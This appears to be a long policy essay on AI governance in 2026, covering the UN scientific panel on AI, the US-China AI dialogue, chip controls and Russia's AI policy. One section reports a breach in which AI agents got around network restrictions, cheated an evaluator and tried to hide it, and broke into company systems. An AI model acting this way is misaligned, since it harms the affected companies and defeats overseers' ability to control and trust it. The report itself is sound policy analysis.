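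The panel describes an evidence dilemma in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may miss their chance by waiting for it. The panel did not estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and it found only limited evidence on whether existing rules work. Governments could cite the report as a reason either to wait or to act.

News coverage emphasised different parts of the panel's preliminary report. Reuters put the danger in its headline, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) opened with the shared evidence that the report offers governments. But Xinhua, China's state news agency, also quoted Bengio's warning that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, so Chinese officials could read the panel's main warning in state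 media.

Some critics thought the panel had placed too little responsibility on AI companies. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected to the panel's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". He traced how official definitions since 2019 have gradually obscured the people who design and build these systems. He considered this a political choice that the panel presented as neutral, and he expected it to influence later policies. He approved of one passage, in which the panel attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

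### The brief on the OpenAI breach

On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about events that were still unfolding when the July report came out. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions and communicated across runs that were supposed to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the brief, no human directed the individual steps. The panel drew on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR and wider research.

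In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio listed three conditions that together could make people lose control of an AI system: it has a goal its developers did not intend, it can pursue that goal, and nothing around it prevents it from doing so. All three had now occurred together in a real system outside the laboratory. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and it noted that stopping this incident did not show that people could control more capable agents. It also observed that no single country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is a fairly good argument for some kind of international body. Two days after the brief came out, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security.

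Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, disagreed with almost everything about the brief. Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed the panel. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. The company gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They wanted the panel to emphasise the company's legal liability, which doesn't depend on contested ideas about catastrophe. They also objected to wording that attributes motives to software, such as a passage about agents "willingly" making a sacrifice for the group.

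The critics are right about some of the wording, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The panel did say that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that terms such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for behaviour that follows from corporate choices. It also discussed liability and its difficulties, such as proving causation. And a company could be fully liable for an accident that nobody yet knows how to prevent. Liability raises a harder problem for international governance, because a claim against an American company would probably go through American courts, so critics who want that remedy need American cooperation at least as much as the panel does.

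### Two other scientific bodies

The nearest models for the panel are the IPCC, which assesses climate science, and the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads.

| | UN Scientific Panel | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Two UN bodies, 1988 | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, 2023 |
| Governments' role in the text | None | Approve the summaries line by line | Nominate advisers, but the authors decide |
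| Pace | Yearly, plus briefs | Six to seven years per assessment | Yearly |
| US position in 2026 | Voted against the list of members | Announced its withdrawal | Nominated no adviser |

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries, help decide which questions it examines, and comment on drafts. Council on Foreign Relations fellow Oweke notes that the approval process has become harder as climate change has become more political. In the negotiations over the AI panel, developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel and more say in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, and they largely got their way. The AI panel doesn't need approval from governments or UN officials for what it publishes.

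The American vote has done the panel little direct harm because governments don't approve its reports. At the IPCC, where governments approve summaries line by line, one determined delegation can hold up a summary for days and weaken its wording. But a government that has approved a sentence about climate science can't easily call it foreign propaganda afterwards. By contrast, any government can ignore the AI panel's findings without contradicting itself.

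The panel's other advantage is speed. A seven-year cycle would be far too slow for frontier AI, and the panel produced its brief on the Hugging Face breach about two months after the events it describes. Working this fast leaves less time for checking. Oweke points out that long cycles allow extensive review of drafts, and that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel released the breach brief as an "advance unedited version".

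The International AI Safety Report came out of the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. Bengio and colleagues write that its experts had full discretion over the content. The United States and China both nominated advisers for the first edition, in January 2025. China, the United Kingdom and other countries nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, but the United States did not. Russia nominated none for either edition. American researchers continued to contribute, including the economist Daron Acemoglu, who was a senior adviser. Losing American backing does not seem to have stopped the experts from assembling the evidence, although it may have made American officials less likely to read it.

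The UN panel adds little new science on frontier risk beyond the Safety Report. It cites that report for several of its main points, including the one about developer goodwill, and the two bodies share a leader, so their agreement does not amount to two independent confirmations. The panel does add a broader mandate from the Assembly and members from all five of the UN's regional groups. That may make its findings easier to accept for governments that had no part in the Bletchley process, including Russia, which voted for the panel and has a member on it.

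### The Geneva dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the UN's AI for Good summit. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), Guterres called for a global governance mechanism and said any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust". He particularly stressed protecting children. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, spoke about sexual deepfakes of women and girls. Other participants discussed the digital divide, human rights and technological cooperation, and the scientific panel presented its report.

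The August 2025 resolution asked only for a summary of the dialogue, drafted by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Governments did not negotiate a declaration, and nobody accepted any new obligation. Xinhua wrote that the dialogue itself had called for an inclusive and collaborative system of AI governance, which makes the outcome sound more official than it was. Frontier AI was also only a small part of the agenda. Two of the seven themes listed in the resolution directly concern it: the safety and security of AI systems, and human oversight of them.

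The dialogue was open to all 193 UN members, as well as companies, academics and civil society. The UN's website for the event featured Guterres, Baerbock, the two co-chairs and Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, none of whom was American, Chinese or Russian. The list doesn't show which officials those countries sent, but it suggests that the UN had no senior figure from Washington or Beijing to advertise. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) concluded that the summer's meetings had shown the United States and China moving further apart.

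Even talks on AI governance were new to many governments. The panel's report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of the subject. Those countries mainly want computing power, training and access to AI. At the February vote, China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and the main bloc of developing countries made a similar appeal. The dialogue risks becoming a forum for development aid, with little discussion of frontier AI. But countries may be more willing to accept safety rules from a process that has given them something they wanted.

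The second dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the AI institute in Montreal that Bengio founded. It has a harder task, because its co-chairs must consult governments and try to reach common understandings on priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) recommends that the new co-chairs use the panel's work to guide the consultations. Governments usually reach such understandings by consensus, so the United States could probably insist on weaker wording if it takes part, or discredit the result by staying away. A statement that everyone can accept may mention little more than training and voluntary cooperation.

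The Assembly can also reconsider the future of both bodies during that review, in the session that begins in September 2027. The voting rule there favours the panel, because the United States can't abolish it if the panel's supporters keep a majority close to their earlier 117 to 2.

### Does the advice matter if Washington ignores it?

There is a fairly strong case that the panel and dialogue can do little without American support. The panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, compared with 15% for China. American institutions produced 59 of the world's 107 notable AI models that year. Rules adopted elsewhere would miss most of the laboratories where a frontier accident could begin. Better evidence can calm a race between two states only if the more sceptical one believes it, and the United States, which voted against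 appointing the panel's members, seems unlikely to be persuaded by their report.

Members of Congress, state legislators, judges, voters and company staff can use the panel's findings without the president's permission. The current panel will do almost all its work under an administration that opposes it, because its members' terms end on 11 February 2029, about three weeks after the next president takes office. But American policy may change, and later panels may not face the same opposition.

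Other governments have some power over American companies that want to sell in their countries. The European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems on its market to report serious incidents, and Australia is planning mandatory standards for frontier developers. Most governments lack the technical staff to assess frontier models themselves, so the panel is more useful to them than to the United States, which has its own testers and is home to most of the companies.

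Climate science offers a precedent. At UN talks in Poland in December 2018, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. Their refusal did not stop the report from influencing policy elsewhere. Six months later Britain made net-zero emissions by 2050 a legal target, on official advice that drew heavily on the report, and many other countries set similar goals. Global emissions kept rising, however. The AI panel also has a disadvantage compared with the IPCC, because every country has emissions to cut but very few have a frontier laboratory to restrain.

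No one can yet point to a major law that exists because of the panel, but its first report is only five months old. On the evidence so far, American opposition has not limited what the panel can publish or kept its findings from other governments. The panel is limited more by what it can learn. It could write its brief on the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed what had happened and METR was able to investigate. In the Medicare case, however, OpenAI took nearly twelve weeks to tell even the Australian government, and until then the panel would have had nothing to assess. An American, EU or Australian law requiring frontier developers to promptly report serious incidents to the public would probably help the panel more than an American vote in its favour.

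## Why does the United States reject UN governance of AI and yet negotiate with China?

In March 2024 the United States wrote the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI. More than 120 other countries, including China, co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The resolution promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and urged governments to stop using systems that could not operate within human rights law. It was not binding and did not cover military uses. That July the United States also supported a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI. In February 2026, however, it voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Seven months later it agreed to hold talks on AI with China, even though it had cited China's influence as a reason to distrust international bodies.

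The change began when Donald Trump took office in January 2025. On his first day, he revoked an order by Joe Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. A few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration.

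### The stated case against the UN

In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House objected that the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and other bodies had too often promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct that did not fit American values. It also complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told American officials to use their position in these bodies to argue for rules that favour innovation and counter authoritarian influence, and did not recommend withdrawing.

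Two months later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council more bluntly that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI. He also listed worry about existential risk among the obstacles to progress. Yet a day earlier Trump had told the General Assembly that he would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive part. The administration objected to the UN governing AI, but apparently not to the UN using AI to enforce a weapons treaty.

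US policy on this has barely changed since. Kratsios repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, although the United States, China and dozens of other countries endorsed that summit's voluntary declaration. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Just after the September summit with China, Kratsios wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

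American officials have given four main reasons for rejecting UN governance of AI, some stronger than others: innovation, sovereignty, the UN's lack of competence and Chinese influence.

The argument about innovation is at least consistent with Trump's resistance to AI regulation at home. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. He thinks California regulates AI too heavily, so he is unlikely to welcome rules negotiated among 193 governments. Whether international rules would slow American companies depends on the rules, and a duty to report serious accidents would slow a frontier developer very little.

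Sovereignty is a weaker reason, since no UN body can impose AI rules on the United States against its will. But American officials can reasonably fear indirect pressure, because other countries may copy a UN principle into laws that American companies must obey when they operate there.

The administration has a point about the UN's competence, since the UN has few people who can evaluate a frontier model. But this is a reason to give the UN limited tasks, and the scientific panel's task is already limited.

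China does have influence in the General Assembly through its close ties with the large bloc of developing countries, but an American boycott does nothing to reduce that influence and probably increases it. The Action Plan's original advice, to stay and argue, addressed this problem better than the policy that followed.

Some of the hostility has little to do with AI. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, nearly half of them connected with the UN. This administration would probably have resisted an AI body anywhere in the UN system.

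### Reasons that officials mention less often

Outside analysts often infer that the United States also wants to keep its lead in AI and protect its companies. There is plenty of evidence for the first motive. The Action Plan's main title was *Winning the Race*, and in September 2026 Trump told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The leading state has the most to lose from any rule that applies equally to everyone, and in the UN it would negotiate with many states that have no frontier developer to restrain.

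The second motive is harder to judge. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies, so he uses American power on their behalf. But the companies have become less hostile to international arrangements. ABC News reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on 23 September 2026, the day before the summit with China. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had announced a precautionary slowdown that month, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had also scaled back development. OpenAI called for secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to share warnings. Company lobbying may explain why Washington opposes particular regulations, but it doesn't explain very well why Washington opposes the UN discussing AI.

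Negotiating with China while rejecting UN governance makes more sense if the United States aims to keep its lead in AI. China is the only other country with developers near the frontier, so it can offer restraint or information that a majority in the General Assembly cannot. In talks between two governments, no third country votes, and either side can withdraw without leaving behind an institution that continues without it. Former American officials argue in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that discussing AI safety also gives Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably expect to learn something about the United States in return, which limits how much either side will want to reveal.

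### How the dialogue came about

Under Biden, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for a first official discussion of AI risks, but no second round followed. Trump and President Xi Jinping revived the idea of talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited that visit with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. But the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, judged in *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing wanted to buy time and forestall new American tariffs and export controls.

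These commercial interests shaped the talks. In early September, Reuters reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side, according to *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026) from the Chinese-language news site 华侨网. The two delegations discussed AI during their eighth round of trade negotiations, on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports that Bessent called the talks "very successful". At the talks, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

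Trump and Xi approved the plan at their summit in Washington, and each government then published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which are almost the same apart from the name of the technology.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
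| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text kept the old term. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and his administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve that term for systems far more capable than people. If the dialogue covered only such systems, neither government would have to report an accident with today's models. Nobody seems to intend this, so the difference matters little for now. It would matter a good deal in a legal text, which would have to specify the systems its duties covered.

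The agreement was modest. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details and found no major breakthroughs. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management showed an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders.

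On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the US-China AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* from the financial news service 华尔街见闻.

### Bessent's speech and the meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, when he spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in charge of the technology. They had agreed, he said, to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding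 between our two systems". He also warned that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development.

Testing practice is a sensible subject for such an exchange. If Chinese testers find a reliable way to detect when a model behaves well only because it is being observed, American companies can use the method without learning how China trains its models. But Bessent was describing the American side's hopes. The Chinese summary of the September agreement did not mention testing or human control as areas of work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

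Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. They were conspicuously friendly. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The meeting produced two results on AI, both known mainly from what Americans said afterwards.

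Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This was a slight change in tone from September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he also said he opposed strong regulation meant to control the technology and would not allow it.

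The other result, Bessent told CNBC, was an agreement between the presidents that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In Reuters' account of the interview, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said at one point that the promise covered "any military decisions" and at another that it covered only "major" operations. These are very different commitments, because armed forces already use AI for many small decisions and a person could not review each one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

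It is less clear whether the dialogue itself met in November. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Trump and Bessent afterwards described a conversation between two presidents, with no agenda for officials or findings from them. Perhaps both governments count that conversation as the promised exchange. If so, they kept to the schedule, but officials probably did not have time to compare testing methods in an hour that also covered farm exports, tariffs and Iran.

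### What would happen if something went wrong?

Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. In his November speech, Bessent gave no start date for the channel and no details of how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

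The threshold for reporting incidents is difficult to set. The Americans first proposed to cover incidents that threaten national security. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July attacked an American company, and the Medicare breach is not known to have exposed patient records, so an official could easily have decided that neither case qualified. Yet the scientific panel treated the Hugging Face breach as an important warning about losing control of AI. A lower threshold would catch more of these early cases, but it would require each government to tell its main rival about embarrassing weaknesses in its companies' systems.

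Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. For example, if an American company's agent escaped its test environment and entered the network of a Chinese power company, Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American computers. A quick message saying that nobody had ordered the intrusion might prevent retaliation, but only if Beijing believed it, and a government caught spying would have good reason to send the same message. The sender would need to supply evidence, such as records of the agent's actions. The published texts do not oblige either side to do so.

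The public statements also do not say who would receive an alert. The Treasury has led the talks for the United States, but the government's specialists in testing frontier models work at the Commerce Department. If an alert reached the Treasury at night, someone there would have to know whom to contact. EconoTimes reports that the statements also leave open what either government should do after a warning. Neither has promised to investigate, stop a model or even reply.

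China has ignored such channels before when relations were bad. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled several military contacts with the United States, which resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel that belongs to trade negotiations is also vulnerable because the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi can discuss an extension at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but if they fell out over tariffs, the AI talks might stop too.

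A government also has to know about an incident before it can report it, and OpenAI was slow to disclose the Medicare breach. A California law in force since January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report certain critical incidents, but those reports go to a state agency. So even with a working line to Beijing, the United States could be unable to report an incident because the company involved had not yet told anyone in Washington.

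### Chips and copying

The most persistent quarrel is about computer chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips, partly to preserve its military advantage. Trump relaxed the restrictions in December 2025 by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. In November 2026 Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind".

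On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. This closed a gap, because developers can train models on chips in another country without importing them. Around the same time, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Mao Ning responded that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles, according to the China News Service report *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026).

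Bessent insists that competition does not affect the understanding on military AI. He may be right about that promise, which requires little of either side, but competition is harder to separate from the rest of the dialogue. The chip controls are meant to keep China behind, and in AsiaOne's report Bessent described American laboratories' lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official who hears this will naturally wonder whether an American safety proposal is another way to slow China down.

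American officials have a suspicion of their own, about distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the practice is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

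On 8 September, less than three weeks before the Washington summit, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials at talks in July had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason China had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one of several reasons.

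How much Chinese developers rely on copying American models through distillation affects the case for restraint as well as commercial fairness. If they rely on it heavily, they would find it hard to move far ahead of those models, and the fear that China would race past a United States that slowed down is somewhat exaggerated. That fear is better founded if distillation explains only a small part of their progress. American officials who say that copying is China's main method therefore weaken a common argument against restraint, though few of them seem to draw that conclusion.

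Distillation also complicates technical cooperation. A thorough safety test produces many of a model's answers on dangerous subjects, and those answers could help a rival train its own model. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even these.

### What an American president can promise

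Even if the talks went well and both presidents wanted a binding treaty, the US Constitution would let the president ratify it only if two-thirds of the senators present approved, or 67 if all 100 voted. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs substantial support from both. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. In 2012 a UN convention on the rights of disabled people fell short of two-thirds, with 61 votes to 38, although it was largely modelled on existing American law.

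Presidents often avoid the Senate by making executive agreements or political commitments. The September agreement with China is among the least formal of these. It consists of two parallel announcements, and a later president could abandon it without breaking a law. Ng reports that Trump assured Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in power. Even if both men keep their word until Trump's term ends in January 2029, a developer planning a data centre that will run for a decade cannot rely on the arrangement, and neither can a Chinese government deciding what to give up in return.

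A president's signature alone also does not oblige a private company to do anything. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report their safety tests, but Trump ended the requirement by signing an order, so lasting limits on American laboratories would need a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three serious proposals that were before members of Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

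The proposals differ in how strictly they would regulate AI developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

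None of these bills has become law, and any that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The Republicans' losses in the midterm elections may improve the chances of a vote. But Trump has said he will not allow strong regulation of AI, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses.

A domestic law would nevertheless help the talks with China more than another summit would. Evaluators inside American companies could report an accident to the government within hours, and the government could then use the alert channel to warn China. If a regulator had the power to block a model, an American negotiator could promise restraint that the government could enforce, whereas at present China would have to trust that the companies agreed.

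### Do bilateral talks help or hinder wider agreements?

Those who think the US-China talks undercut the UN can find their best evidence in Kratsios's position, which is to support the talks on condition that they do not lead to global governance. If the two strongest AI powers settle matters between themselves, other governments lose much of their influence over the result, and the UN's yearly dialogue may be left with training programmes and development aid. Third countries would also bear risks that the arrangement does not cover. Australia suffered the Medicare breach, for example, but under the channel as Bessent describes it, the United States would warn China of a serious incident and have no obligation to Australia.

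China describes the relationship between the two tracks differently. On 28 September, a reporter asked whether the dialogue with the United States would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China wanted the UN to be the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China risks little by saying this, since support for the UN is popular with developing countries and the United States is certain to refuse. Still, Beijing has not publicly accepted the American condition.

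The opposite view is that a bilateral understanding has to come first, because no rule for frontier AI would work if the United States or China ignored it, and two governments can agree more easily than 193. Climate diplomacy offers some support. In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi jointly announced targets for their countries' emissions, and many diplomats think this made possible the Paris Agreement, which followed thirteen months later. But Obama and Xi both openly wanted a global agreement. The present American government wants the bilateral talks partly because they are not global, so the climate precedent shows what such talks can lead to under a different policy in Washington.

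The dialogue has probably been too limited so far to do the UN much harm. The United States had rejected UN governance a year before it agreed to the talks, and it would have been very unlikely to accept UN rules if the talks had failed. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's value for global competition makes it very difficult "to take aggressive action together". They would face the same difficulty in any larger forum.

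The talks could still help other countries if the two governments published some of what they agreed. A shared definition of a serious AI incident, for example, would reveal no secrets about either side's models. Australia or the European Union could write that definition into its reporting rules, and American and Chinese companies operating there would have to follow it, whether or not Washington accepted a role for the UN.

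## What does Russia want, and how much does its consent matter?

Russia is not part of the talks between Washington and Beijing, and no Russian company builds models near the frontier. Tortoise Media, a British news company, ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries in its 2024 index of AI investment, innovation and use, behind India and Brazil. Russia is further behind in computing power. In 2025, all countries outside the United States and China, including Russia, together had 10% of the capacity in the largest known AI clusters, according to the UN panel.

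In February 2024 President Vladimir Putin revised Russia's national AI strategy, which aims to raise the combined power of the country's supercomputers from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least one exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) by 2030. A single American machine, El Capitan, reached 1.7 exaflops in 2024. Chervonenkis, the most powerful Russian computer on the public Top500 list, belongs to the search company Yandex and has 1,592 Nvidia chips. The American company xAI opened a data centre in 2024 with 100,000 chips of a newer and faster type. Owners don't have to list their machines publicly, so Russia probably has more computing power than the list shows, but it would need dozens of times more to compete at the frontier.

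The two main Russian developers are Yandex and Sberbank, the state-controlled bank behind GigaChat. They can train large models. In November 2025 Sberbank released a version of GigaChat with 702 billion parameters for anyone to download. But Yandex acknowledged earlier that year that it had started training one of its best models, YandexGPT 5 Pro, from the weights of Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba. This is a sensible way to save money, and Russian companies can keep doing it as long as Chinese developers publish their models.

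Sanctions explain much of the shortage of chips. The United States and its allies restricted exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Nvidia stopped selling there. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in 2023 that graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, were the hardware hardest to replace. Some processors still reach Russia. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had sent Russia 1,111 Dell servers, worth about $300 million, of a type that can hold eight AI chips each. If every server was full, they held nearly 9,000 chips, several times as many as Chervonenkis but less than a tenth as many as xAI's 2024 data centre.

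Russia has also lost specialists. Its digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT workers, a tenth of the industry, had left that year and not returned. In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business and kept about 1,300 employees abroad. The parent, now called Nebius, rents out AI data centres. In 2025 it signed a $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft, so some engineers who might have built computing capacity for Russia are now building it for an American company.

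### Sovereignty at home, equality abroad

In 2017, Putin said that the leader in AI would rule the world. He also said that he would not want anyone to gain a monopoly, and that if Russia took the lead it would share its know-how with other countries, as it does with nuclear technology. Russia did not take the lead, but opposition to a monopoly is still the centre of its AI policy.

At home, Russia wants "technological sovereignty", a principle of its national AI strategy since 2019. The strategy defines this as the necessary degree of independence in AI, achieved partly by preferring Russian technology. In 2023 Putin called the dominance of foreign models in Russia unacceptable and dangerous, and complained that Western systems ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture. Abroad, Russia wants the UN at the centre of AI governance and more equal access to the technology. In July 2025 it joined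 Brazil, India, China and the other BRICS members in calling for both.

These aims suit Russia's position. It has little commercial weight in AI, but in the General Assembly it has one vote, the same as the United States, and can propose texts on the technology. Its emphasis on sovereignty helps keep any resulting rules from applying to its own laboratories.

On 1 October 2026, at the yearly meeting of the Valdai Club, a forum for Russian officials and foreign specialists, Putin said that the world must work out in good time rules for using AI, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. In late November, at AI Journey, a conference that Sberbank organises, he instead warned that Russia must not let others cut it off from AI technology, the business newspaper Vedomosti reported. He also called for protecting critical infrastructure from AI incidents and for partnerships with private companies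 to build data centres quickly.

Putin has also insisted that Russia itself control the safety of its models. Taken literally, this rules out foreign inspectors, but it is compatible with milder forms of cooperation, such as shared testing methods or accident reports. The American and Chinese governments would probably take a similar position on their own models. Russian politicians show some interest in the risks that worry frontier researchers. Senator Alexei Pushkov said that AI had "learned to lie" to its operators and creators, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the parliament's newspaper.

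Putin has also tried to build an alternative to Western forums. In December 2024 he announced the AI Alliance Network, which brings together national AI associations and development institutions from BRICS members and other interested countries. The members can organise joint research, but they have no authority over governments or frontier developers. Russia is not the obvious leader of such a group, because countries that want good models they can adapt, or eventually chips that the United States does not control, will mostly look to China. China proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in 2025. Vesti, the Russian state broadcaster's news site, reported on 18 November 2026 that there was now an agreement to create it.

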